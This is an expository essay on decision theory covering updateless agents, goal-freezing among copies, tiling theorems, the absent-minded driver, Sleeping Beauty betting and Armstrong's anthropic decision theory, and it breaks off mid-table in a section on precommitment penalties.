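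Wei Dai asked which copies the compromise should include. If an agent freezes its goals before it is copied, all its copies will agree and have nothing to compromise about. The alternative is to compromise among the copies that would have existed if it hadn't frozen its goals, and Wei Dai asked what would justify counting those.

Another commenter doubts that trades which benefit everyone are the main reason to fix one's goals. Different later versions of an agent will probably reason alike, so each can treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will do, and they can cooperate without changing their goals. The commenter thinks that fixing one's goals also changes which later selves come to exist, and lets the earlier self help versions that can gain a lot, at the expense of versions that can give a lot. Despite the losses to some versions, the commenter thinks it would be good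 overall to stop one's values from changing.

This seems right about copies that exist at the same time and face the same choice, but it works less well for the art and music example. Once the coin has landed heads, there is no music lover who might have made paintings, so an agent that updates gains nothing by making songs. Christiano accepts a similar limit for the creature whose goals change every day. Tuesday's creature might repay Monday's for its help, but once it knows how much help it received, only updateless reasoning would give it a reason to. When only one copy has a choice, no trade is possible, and the earlier self's plan is a pure transfer of the kind the commenter describes.

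The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy holds more firmly that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about one's copies, and that not doing so is a failure of rationality. She compares this failure to present bias. Humans might really have either kind of disagreement between selves, but she thinks rational agents should be able to negotiate internally until they act as one coherent agent.

This is good advice for an egoist who has not yet been copied, because both copies are still part of its future. It is harder to see why precommitting would *always* be sensible. The copy that already knows it has the choice would lose 1 unit by doing so, and the other copy has nothing to offer it in a negotiation.

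Wei Dai treats the matter as unsolved. His 2023 list of seven problems that updateless decision theory had raised or left open begins with the inconsistency of indexical values. The theory avoids this problem only because its utility functions rank whole worlds and have no place for "I". People seem to have indexical values, and the theory doesn't tell them how to handle such values. Wei Dai also finds it unclear how people, who can't read their own source code, should work out which other agents' decisions are linked to theirs.

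Another problem on the list is whether every agent would want to become updateless. Suppose most agents in a population are updateless, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen partner. The updateless agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and the few causal agents defect and do better. A causal agent in that population would therefore lose by becoming updateless. One reply is that the advantage comes from belonging to a small group that a larger one can't identify, but Wei Dai notes that a few updateless agents among many causal ones would have no such advantage.

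### What the proofs assume

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to prove that an updateless agent would have no reason to change itself. In their terms, one self *trusts* another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

Demski and colleagues describe an agent with a policy that names an action for each observation. Some actions are self-modifications that force the policy to give certain responses later. For every self-modifying policy, they define an effective policy that produces the same outward behavior without self-modification. A robot following the effective policy would pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron, then behave as the rewired robot would have.

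The updateless agent in their first theorem chooses its whole policy at once. If $p$ is its prior, meaning its probabilities before any observation, it picks

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_p[\,u \mid \text{my policy is } \pi\,].$$

The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. A world in which agents got lower utility for running on one kind of chip would not be fair. Under this assumption, any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective counterpart, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

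The researchers find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They therefore consider an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too.

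An agent like this might well want to modify itself. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent never gets stuck in such a trap, which is close to assuming that it believes its own decisions are good. The third theorem makes a more informative assumption. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, but it knows which rule it will follow, and it expects the choice this rule produces to be worth at least as much as the best pair of actions it could pick now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response and can't trigger others.

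Even with these assumptions, the theorems show only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent. They also assume that the agent has a single utility function and a single prior throughout. They don't cover an agent whose goals will narrow as it learns who it is, or what an agent should do about goals that have already changed. The researchers describe the results as mathematical sketches. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a research mentoring programme, Demski has since turned to modelling trust between agents that do update.

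### The date of the commitment

An agent that chooses by a fixed prior needs a source for that prior. Demski counts this as a disadvantage of the updateless view, because causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present state of mind. A prior from very early on may also be a poor basis for decisions. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic page, says that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn", and collects proposals for letting the agent change its probabilities to some extent.

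Demski and colleagues give an example in which how much an agent should update depends on the sort of predictor it will meet. Suppose Omega's coin may be biased, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the ones it did see make no difference, and if every bias was equally likely at the start, the agent should always pay.

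The date also affects which goals the agent ends up with. Suppose the agent with present bias first gets the chance to freeze its goals on day 1. It will keep the weights it has then, which count day 1 in full and every later day at half. It will be patient about any choice that concerns only later days, because those days all have the same weight, but it will still take the 100 on day 1. If it had been able to freeze its goals on day 0, it would have waited for the 150.

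Predictions raise the same difficulty. A commenter on *Can you control the past?* describes Alice and Bob, two causal decision theorists who talk things over and adopt a new decision theory for the effects they expect it to have. The change can only influence predictions made after their talk. So in Newcomb's problem they take one box if the prediction came after the talk and both boxes if it came before, even if the predictor foresaw exactly how the talk would end. The commenter doesn't think this is sane behaviour, and concludes that a causal agent can't fully repair itself.

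An updateless agent avoids this by asking what it would have committed to before anything happened, whether or not it existed then or could commit itself. That would give Alice and Bob a consistent answer. But an agent that isn't already updateless needs some reason to ask the question. The inequality at the start of this discussion compares futures by the agent's current goals, so an agent whose goals have already changed will use the new ones. If Omega's coin has landed heads and the agent has updated, it has good reason to become someone who pays in future muggings, but no reason to pay in this one.

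Time-slice theorists see nothing wrong with this, and DiGiovanni defends their view in *Against dynamic consistency*. If they are right, a self that exists after the split has no obligation to return to an earlier self's goals, even if the earlier self would have frozen them given the chance. The later self can still sensibly protect its present goals from further changes.

The egoist might not think about any of this before it is copied. Suppose one copy then wakes up and learns that it has the choice and can now edit its goals. It would benefit from freezing them, since someone might copy it again and it would want the new copies to help each other. But it would be freezing the goals of the copy with the choice, so it would still take the 1 unit and leave the other copy without the 2 units.

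## What consistency axioms establish for copies

A copy may wake up facing a choice that no earlier self planned for. General principles of consistency, such as the rule that an agent shouldn't pay to undo its own decisions, might still settle what it should do. They are most likely to work when the copies share a goal. Even then, a copy may not know which copy it is, which complicates applying the principles.

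### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second exit takes him home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced this driver to show that a plan can seem to go wrong without any change in tastes. They also mention an older reading of such problems, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents have the same interests and instructions but act at different times. On this reading, the drivers at the two exits are like two copies with a shared goal.

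If the driver has to do the same definite thing at both exits, he should continue, because always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. But he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. (Randomising helps only because he may face the same choice twice on one trip. Otherwise some definite plan would do at least as well.)

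Now suppose he arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and, under this plan, reaches the second on two trips out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore find it natural for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Call this belief $\alpha$. If he now adopts a new value of $p$ for the rest of the trip, he expects

$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p).$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the best probability $p$ of continuing is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So the driver wants to change his plan, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. Changing it would be a mistake by the standards he had in the bar, since a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1 per trip.

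The proof that an agent with a fixed goal keeps to its plan doesn't apply to the absent-minded driver, because it assumes that the agent's choices don't affect which state of the world is true. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second exit" depends on what the driver did at the first. The driver may also reach both exits on one trip, so learning that he is at an exit doesn't rule out any trip.

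### Changing only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. The calculation that favoured 1/3 let the driver reset his behaviour at both exits at once. They argue that he can choose only what he does at his current exit. He will reason the same way at the other exit, but he must treat what he does there as given.

Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, which averages 1.6. If he continues and this is the first exit, his expected payoff is $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4 = 2$. If he continues and this is the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing therefore averages $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$. Since exiting and continuing are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

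Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their own paper, after discussions with Aumann, and proved that the best plan always passes such a test. But the result depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. They also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on that trip. Under this rule, the driver assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan.

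Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a plan is good. In *the absent minded driver*, Wei Dai notes that several choices can pass when only one is best, as with the agent that presses the red button because it expects its other self to press red. He adds that no choice passes if the driver can't randomise. A driver who expects to continue at both exits thinks he is equally likely to be at either, so exiting now is worth 2 to him and continuing only 1. A driver who expects to exit at both must be at the first, so he would rather continue and get home. Wei Dai prefers updateless choice, which here means working out the plan again at the exit and carrying it out.

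Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the assumption behind the test is plausible but not required. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he may soon face the same choice with the same reasons. This is a fair question, and it applies even more strongly to exact copies.

But a driver who thinks he is choosing for both exits also has to revise his belief about where he is, because that belief depends on $p$. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay replaces 0.6 with $1/(1+p)$, which changes the expected payoff to $(8p-6p^2)/(1+p)$. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.53, still not the planned 2/3. The commenter explains that the formula counts a trip past both exits twice, though it has only one payoff. Counting each trip once gives $4p - 3p^2$ again.

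Piccione and Rubinstein also express the problem as a test for a computer program that the driver consults at each exit. After recommending a strategy, the program offers to replace itself with one that always continues with some fixed probability. If the program recommends the best plan and the driver believes he would have turned down the offer at any earlier exit, he will accept a replacement that continues with probability 1/3. The only strategy he would never want to replace is to exit with probability 5/9, which was worth only about 1.19 in the bar.

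*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, by Itzhak Gilboa, avoids the difficulty by describing the driver as two agents, so that neither meets the same choice twice. Piccione and Rubinstein object that two separate agents could do something the driver can't. One could always exit while the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2 if each is equally likely to act first. Copies that can't tell themselves apart can't divide the roles like this either.

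The two sides still agree that the driver should commit to the best initial plan, and Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper calls such commitment "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The dispute is about what reasoning at the exit would lead him to follow the plan.

### Sleeping Beauty

An agent's beliefs can change in these problems even though it has learned nothing unexpected. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Before setting off, he thinks the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both. At an intersection, not knowing which one it is, he thinks the chance is 1/3.

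Suppose someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car drives past both. If he buys it before the trip, he expects to lose $5. If he buys it at an intersection, he expects to gain about $3. Aumann and colleagues see no inconsistency, because an offer repeated at every intersection is a different bet from a single offer before the trip. If he plans to buy at every intersection, he will have two tickets on the trips that win, so he expects to gain $5 from the plan even before setting off.

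The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure. On Sunday, Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator version has no original Beauty. A machine tosses the coin and creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, in separate but identical rooms.

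Halfers and thirders disagree about how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she already knew she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because she could be having any of three awakenings and has no reason to think one more likely than another.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
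| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

If Beauty then learns that it is Monday and conditionalises, a halfer's credence in heads rises to 2/3 and a thirder's to 1/2. Conditionalisation therefore rules out answering 1/2 both before and after, as many people would like to do. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) challenges the halfer's claim that waking brings no information by adding an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty.

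Thirders weight each occasion by its chance of happening and divide by the expected number of occasions. This rule gave the driver his 0.6. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls the general version "generalized thirding".

Bets don't easily settle the dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein show that someone with halfer beliefs can fall for a kind of money pump. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can accept a bet that wins 1.1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her expects to gain 0.05, so she accepts. But on tails she loses twice, so she loses an average of 0.45 per experiment. A halfer who realises that she will make the same choice at both awakenings counts both losses and refuses.

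Armstrong notes that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows causal decision theory, so one can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets without knowing her decision theory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) cites several studies of which combinations of credence and decision theory avoid money pumps.

The philosophers Rachael Briggs and Christopher Hitchcock have used betting arguments to support thirder credences. Armstrong objects that these arguments make an assumption about how much Beauty at one awakening cares about losses at another. He therefore tries to work out what she should do using only the coin's probability of 1/2, without giving her any credence about which awakening this is.

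### Armstrong's three principles

Under Armstrong's principle of *diachronic consistency*, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore commit herself for both Monday and Tuesday, as long as her preferences stay the same.

Under the principle of *irrelevant outside details*, identical agents facing identical choices, with identical consequences and probabilities, will make the same decisions, however the problem came about. To motivate this principle, Armstrong imagines that Beauty wakes with no memory of her life before Monday, and that someone offers to restore those memories for a fee while she decides. It seems she shouldn't pay, since nothing she might remember would be relevant to her decision.

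*Linked decisions* are decisions that can't vary independently. For example, if two exact copies receive the same offer, they either both accept or both refuse. Under the principle of *irrelevant inside details*, agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the set-up and the possible linked decisions are the same, each agent gets the same utility from each of those decisions, and all the agents know this.

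Armstrong had worded his first principle differently in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a 2011 online essay. That version said that if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier self will never give up anything of value to change the later self's decision. It required the two selves to agree. The later wording is about what an agent can do, and leaves open what a copy should do if nobody has committed it to anything.

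A commenter on the 2011 essay objected that Beauty doesn't know the same things on Sunday as when she wakes. One suggested remedy was to apply the principle to conditional decisions, meaning what the agent would do given each thing it might learn. The earlier self would then not want to change the later self's rule for responding to information, even if the two selves knew different things.

### What copies with a shared goal should pay

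Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on how she adds up gains at different awakenings. If she wants to maximise *total* welfare, she reasons on Sunday that a price of $x$ will lose her $x$ on heads and gain her $1-x$ twice on tails. Buying is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

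which is positive when $x$ is below 2/3. An agent obsessed with paperclips would pay the same, as long as it could spend its winnings on paperclips.

If she wants to maximise *average* welfare, and counts her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, the two gains on tails average to $1-x$. Buying is then worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x,$$

so she should pay no more than 1/2. These two prices match what one would naively expect a thirder and a halfer to pay, but Armstrong derives both from the same probability of 1/2.

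The average also depends on who else Beauty cares about. If she counts $n$ other people, the two gains on tails raise the average by $2(1-x)/(2+n)$, and the loss on heads lowers it by $x/(1+n)$. Setting these equal gives a top price of $(2+2n)/(4+3n)$, which is 1/2 with nobody else, 4/7 with one other person, and close to 2/3 with a very large population. Armstrong compares this to a familiar difficulty for halfers, whose credences can depend on which observers they include in the comparison.

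In all these cases, diachronic consistency allows the Sunday Beauty to commit her later selves to the price she thinks best. The incubator version has no Sunday Beauty, but the axiom of irrelevant outside details implies that its copies should act as if they had been copied from an original. So copies with a shared goal should pay the same prices whether or not an earlier self could have committed them to those prices.

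One might think a shared goal would guarantee this anyway. But copies that agree about what would be best can still miscalculate. Suppose Beauty wants to maximise total welfare, adopts the thirder credence, and also counts the coupon that her other self will buy on tails. She then values buying at

$$\tfrac13(-x) + \tfrac23 \times 2(1-x) = \tfrac43 - \tfrac53x,$$

and pays up to 4/5. At a price of 0.75 this loses an average of 0.125 per experiment. She has counted the second coupon twice, first by raising the probability of tails and then by doubling the gain, much as the driver counted some of his trips twice. The principles rule this out because the Sunday Beauty would never commit her later selves to paying 0.75.

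Armstrong assumes that utility is proportional to money. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has Beauty choose her bets to maximise the rate at which her wealth grows (the Kelly criterion), rather than her expected winnings. Her betting strategy is then the same before she goes to sleep and when she wakes, and no series of bets can guarantee her a loss.

The argument also requires the copies to be exactly alike and to know it. For copies that differ slightly, Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory. Its agents look for *self-confirming linkings*, which are beliefs about how their decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. If two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will make the same choice, each will cooperate, making the belief true. The belief that they will make opposite choices is not self-confirming, because if both hold it, each will defect.

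For example, suppose each copy has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 0.05. At prices below 2/3 or above about 0.72, the belief that both will decide alike is self-confirming. Between those prices it isn't, because among copies that hold the belief, one that likes the colour could buy while one that doesn't would refuse. Armstrong presents this extension as a practical way to secure certain gains and does not claim that rationality requires it. Copies that differ more would also need a fair way to divide the gains.

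### Copies that care only about themselves

Diachronic consistency doesn't cover selfish copies. It makes an exception for future copies with different preferences, and Armstrong says in a note that identical selfish copies have different preferences. So even if there is a Sunday Beauty with a plan, the principle doesn't require her selfish copies to follow it.

Armstrong fills this gap with a principle called "irrelevant inside details". He finds an unselfish agent that gets the same utilities from the same linked decisions as the selfish copy. Diachronic consistency determines what the unselfish agent should pay, and the principle implies that the selfish copy should pay the same.

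To apply it, one has to decide what a selfish copy wants in a world where it was never created. Armstrong calls the two possible people in the incubator case Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it could be either. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, so she is indifferent to a world that contains only Snow White. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself if both exist, but if only one exists, she cares about that person, whichever one it is, because the two have the same mind.

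The table shows the value of buying at a price of $x$, from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

| | Probability | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | $2-2x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Top price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

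The psychologically selfish copy has exactly the same utilities as one that maximises average welfare, so it should pay up to 1/2. The physically selfish copy has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac14(-x) + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34x,$$

which is half that of a copy that maximises total welfare. Halving a utility scale doesn't affect choices, so it should pay up to 2/3.

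A causal decision theorist might object that the principle of irrelevant inside details assumes evidential decision theory, because it treats the copies' decisions as a package. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so one could see it as a deal that benefits all selfish agents. This is less persuasive for the coupon than for a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish copy gains nothing when the other copy buys a coupon. Another objection is that one kind of agent reached its answer by committing itself, and the principle applies that answer to agents that can't make the commitment. That may be reasonable, but it needs a defence other than consistency over time.

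### Why one price became two

In his 2011 essays, Armstrong gave selfish copies a single top price of 1/2. He argued that a selfish copy and one that maximises average welfare should decide alike because both lose $x$ on heads and gain $1-x$ on tails. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, an online essay by the pseudonymous Beluga, argues that selfish copies should pay 2/3.

Beluga imagines that each of the incubator's two cells contains a gnome before the coin is tossed. A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in, but if it sees a human there, it adopts that human's goal. The gnome may be in either cell and the coin may land either way, so there are four equally likely cases. The gnome sees no human in one of them, where the coin lands heads and the machine leaves its cell empty. The coin lands tails in two of the other three, so a gnome that sees a human should think tails has a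 probability of 2/3 and advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. This reasoning is ordinary because the gnome existed before the toss and could have found its cell empty.

The same gnome would give bad advice to a human who wants to maximise total welfare. If it also counts the coupon in the other cell, it will tell that human to pay 4/5, the same miscalculation as before. Beluga explains that a gnome working for such a human should care about the people in both cells, even if its own cell turns out to be empty. A gnome working for a selfish human can't do this, since there may never be a human for it to serve.

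In the discussion that followed, Armstrong observed that his equivalence between selfish copies and average-maximisers concerned the utilities of people who exist, while the argument against it depended on their utilities in worlds where they don't. He found the argument interesting but wasn't convinced, and he doubted that adding gnomes leaves the problem unchanged. If the machine always created two people but cancelled one person's deals on heads, average-maximisers would also pay up to 2/3. The extra person never does anything, but their presence halves the loss on heads, which is enough to change the answer.

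Beluga then replied on behalf of an egoist who would pay only 1/2. This egoist doesn't identify with whoever might have been in the same cell if the coin had landed the other way, and sees no reason to give the gnome's empty cell any weight. The two kinds of selfishness in Armstrong's 2017 paper correspond roughly to the two sides of this exchange. The physically selfish copy is indifferent to worlds without it, as the gnome argument requires, and the psychologically selfish copy keeps the 2011 price of 1/2.

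So the principles don't determine how much a selfish copy should pay until someone has specified what it wants. Armstrong says in a note that these difficulties suggest selfishness isn't a stable concept, and that agents that can change their own definition of it will have a reason to do so.

### Learning that this is Room 1

A further problem arises when a selfish copy finds out which copy it is. Wei Dai raised it in an online exchange with Armstrong about the 2011 version of the theory. Suppose the incubator creates one person in Room 1 on heads, and one person in each of Rooms 1 and 2 on tails. Someone tells a copy that it is in Room 1 and offers it a ticket that pays 1 on heads.

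Armstrong first considered what the copy would want before hearing which room it was in. On heads, a plan to buy if told "Room 1" would gain it $1-x$. On tails, it has a 50% chance of being in Room 2 and not having to pay, so the plan would cost it an average of $x/2$. The coin is fair, so the plan is worth having if

$$(1-x) - \tfrac{x}{2} > 0,$$

which means that $x$ is below 2/3. But once the copy knows it is in Room 1, it no longer cares about anyone in Room 2. Buying now costs it the full $x$ on tails, so it should buy only if $(1-x) - x > 0$, which means that $x$ is below 1/2. At a price of 0.6, it would have committed itself to buying but will refuse when the time comes.

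A trader could exploit this. The copy initially expects to gain 0.05 from a contract requiring it to buy at 0.6 if it is in Room 1, so it would pay 0.04 to sign. After it hears "Room 1", it expects to lose 0.1 from the contract, so it would pay 0.09 to cancel. It has then paid 0.13 and has no contract. Diachronic consistency doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't apply when preferences change.

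Armstrong attributes the reversal to a change in what the copy wants. One way to check is to see what happens if the copy instead has an ordinary credence about which room it is in and conditionalises. A halfer begins with a credence of 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails and Room 1, and 1/4 in tails and Room 2. Before hearing which room it is in, it values the plan to buy at

$$\tfrac12(1-x) + \tfrac14(-x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac34x,$$

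so its top price is 2/3. After hearing "Room 1", its credence in heads is 2/3, and it still pays up to 2/3. A thirder begins with 1/3 in each case and values the plan at $\tfrac13(1-x) - \tfrac13x$, so its top price is 1/2. After hearing "Room 1", its credence in heads is 1/2, and it still pays up to 1/2.

| | Top price before being told | Top price after being told |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's selfish copy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
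| Halfer who conditionalises | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Thirder who conditionalises | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Selfishness alone doesn't produce the reversal, since the halfer and the thirder are as selfish as Armstrong's copy and neither reverses its choice. Both treat Room 2 as a place where they might have been but now know they aren't, so "money for me" works like a fixed goal and the usual proof of consistency applies.

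Two cases remain after a copy hears "Room 1": the coin landed heads, or it landed tails and the copy is in Room 1. The halfer always gives the heads case twice as much weight as the tails case, and the thirder always gives them equal weight. Armstrong's copy starts with the halfer's weights and ends with the thirder's. It keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout, but after hearing "Room 1" it doubles the importance of money in that room on tails.

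Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so the copy's behaviour can't show which of the two is responsible. One could say that it changed its goals, or that it failed to adjust its credence when it should have. Which description is better depends on why it initially gave money in Room 1 only half weight.

If the copy really did care about the two copies' average payoff, its goals have since changed. Suppose the ticket costs 0.6. The occupant of Room 1 gains 0.4 on heads and loses 0.6 on tails, for an expected loss of 0.1. Averaged over both copies, the loss on tails is only 0.3, so the plan has an expected gain of 0.05. The copy was right to want the plan while it cared about both copies, and it is right to refuse now that it cares only about the occupant of Room 1. An outside observer would see no reason to revise the probability of 1/2, because Room 1 is occupied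 however the coin lands.

But if the copy only ever cared about itself, the half weight just reflected its uncertainty about which room it was in. It should then have treated "Room 1" as evidence and kept the same relative weights, so the reversal comes from Armstrong's decision not to give the copy credences about its location. He explains the reversal by saying that the copy's utility on tails used to be the average for both rooms. That fits the first description better, because it is harder to see why an agent that says "everything to me!" would start out with that utility.

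A similar reversal appears in the discussion of Beluga's essay, this time with the original coupon that pays on tails. A copy created on heads is equally likely to be in either cell. One commenter thinks that a halfer who learns which cell it is in would raise its price from 1/2 to 2/3, which would be strange, since neither cell makes tails more likely. But a halfer who conditionalises would still pay 1/2, because it gives credence 1/4 to being in that cell on heads and 1/4 to being there on tails. The price rises only if the copy stops averaging over both cells but doesn't update the coin's probability, as in Room 1.

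Armstrong's later distinction between physical and psychological selfishness helps with the Room 1 case. Suppose chance decides which of Sleeping Beauty and Snow White is created on heads, and which gets Room 1 on tails. The probability that the coin lands heads and Sleeping Beauty is in Room 1 is then 1/4, and the same holds for tails. If she is physically selfish and treats her location as an ordinary fact about the world, she will pay up to 1/2 for the ticket both before and after she learns where she is. The reversal is mainly a problem for psychologically selfish copies.

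### A hundred people and a coin

Wei Dai's other example doesn't involve copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them the result and the other person the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. The obvious answer is that they should pay at most 0.99, but Wei Dai argued that Armstrong's 2011 theory implies 0.50.

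Armstrong replied that it implies 0.99. If everyone who hears "heads" buys at price $x$, 99 people gain $1-x$ on heads and one person loses $x$ on tails. A person who maximises the average welfare of all 100 would therefore buy at any price below 0.99.

Wei Dai replied that this was the wrong average. In the Room 1 case, Armstrong had the selfish copy ignore everyone who couldn't be itself. By the same reasoning, someone who has heard "heads" should ignore everyone who heard "tails". Among those who heard "heads", the average gain is $1-x$ if the coin landed heads and the average loss is $x$ if it landed tails. Since each outcome has probability 1/2, the top price falls to 0.50.

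Armstrong first thought that the selfish person would have to consider that people are much more likely to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads. This seems right, but it amounts to updating on what one has heard, which the theory was meant to avoid. Wei Dai added that if the universe is infinite, everything that can happen does happen somewhere. An agent that updated only when its evidence ruled out being in some possible world would then never update.

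A change of goals is a much less plausible explanation here than in the Room 1 case. Halfers and thirders both arrive at 0.99, because the same 100 people exist whichever way the coin lands and they differ only in what they hear. Each person wanted money for themselves before the toss and wants the same thing afterwards. If it happened many times, each would hear "heads" on 99% of the occasions when the coin landed heads and 1% of those when it landed tails. Before the toss, a plan to buy on hearing "heads" is worth

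$$\tfrac12 \times 0.99(1-x) - \tfrac12 \times 0.01x = \tfrac12(0.99 - x)$$

to each of them. They have no reason to change the plan once they hear it.

This calculation can follow one person through both outcomes of the toss because that person existed before it. The copies in the incubator did not, so to work out how often "I" would be in Room 1, a copy first has to decide whether the person created on heads and the two created on tails all count as possible versions of itself. The answer depends on whether selfishness is physical or psychological, and the three principles give no reason to prefer either answer.

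## How precommitment binds, and when it fails

Armstrong's principle of diachronic consistency assumes that an agent can commit itself to a future decision. He suggests that the agent could put money in escrow, make a public commitment, have itself tied to a mast or rewire its own motivations. It could also decide to be consistent and make the effort, but without a device to bind it, it would need the resoluteness that McClennen defended. A later self has different ways to escape each device.

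### What each device needs

The simplest way to precommit is to remove an option. The ropes hold Ulysses whatever he comes to want. But the agent also has to remove any close substitutes. If the day-0 self locks away the 150 until day 2, the day-1 self may try to borrow against that payment. The day-1 self values the 150 at only 75, so it would sign over the whole sum for 76 that day. The lock therefore needs a rule against pledging the money.

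A penalty leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. It works only if the later self knows about the penalty, expects someone to enforce it and has something to lose. An agent can also hand its money, or the power to decide, to a third party such as a bank or a ship's crew. The third party must then ignore the later self's requests, as Ulysses' men did when he asked to be untied and they tied him tighter.

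Reputation works like a penalty that other people impose by trusting the agent less. Nobody has to hold any money, but the loss comes later, so a self with present bias gives it less weight. With a present bias of 1/2, the day-1 self must expect to lose 50 in future dealings before it will give up a gain of 25 today. Reputation therefore has the least influence on the selves that most need restraining. Formal sanctions are an alternative, but Baddeley notes that governments have found them difficult to impose on central bankers.

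A later self whose goals have been altered has no reason to look for a way out. Even a partial change can help. If the day-0 self could raise its successor's $\beta$ from 1/2 to anything above 2/3, the day-1 self would wait. Raising it to 0.6 wouldn't be enough, but the day-1 self would then gain only 10 by taking the 100, so a smaller penalty would stop it. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models such a combination, in which one party limits another's options and can also pay to change the other's tastes.

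### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a later self can take $S$ now or wait one period for $L$, and the cheapest way out of its bond costs it $c$ now. It will wait if $S - c < \beta L$, so the bond holds if

$$c > S - \beta L.$$

In the example, $S$ is 100, $L$ is 150 and $\beta$ is 1/2, so the day-1 self would pay up to 25 to be released from the commitment. It will use any way out that costs less than 25, however large the official penalty is.

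Whether a fine deters the day-1 self depends on how heavily that self weighs it. If the fine isn't due until day 2, the day-1 self counts only half of it, so the fine has to exceed 50. An immediate fine also has to exceed 50 if someone will collect it only half the time.

| Fine for taking the 100 | What the day-1 self does | Worth to the day-0 self | Worth to the day-1 self |
|---|---|---|---|
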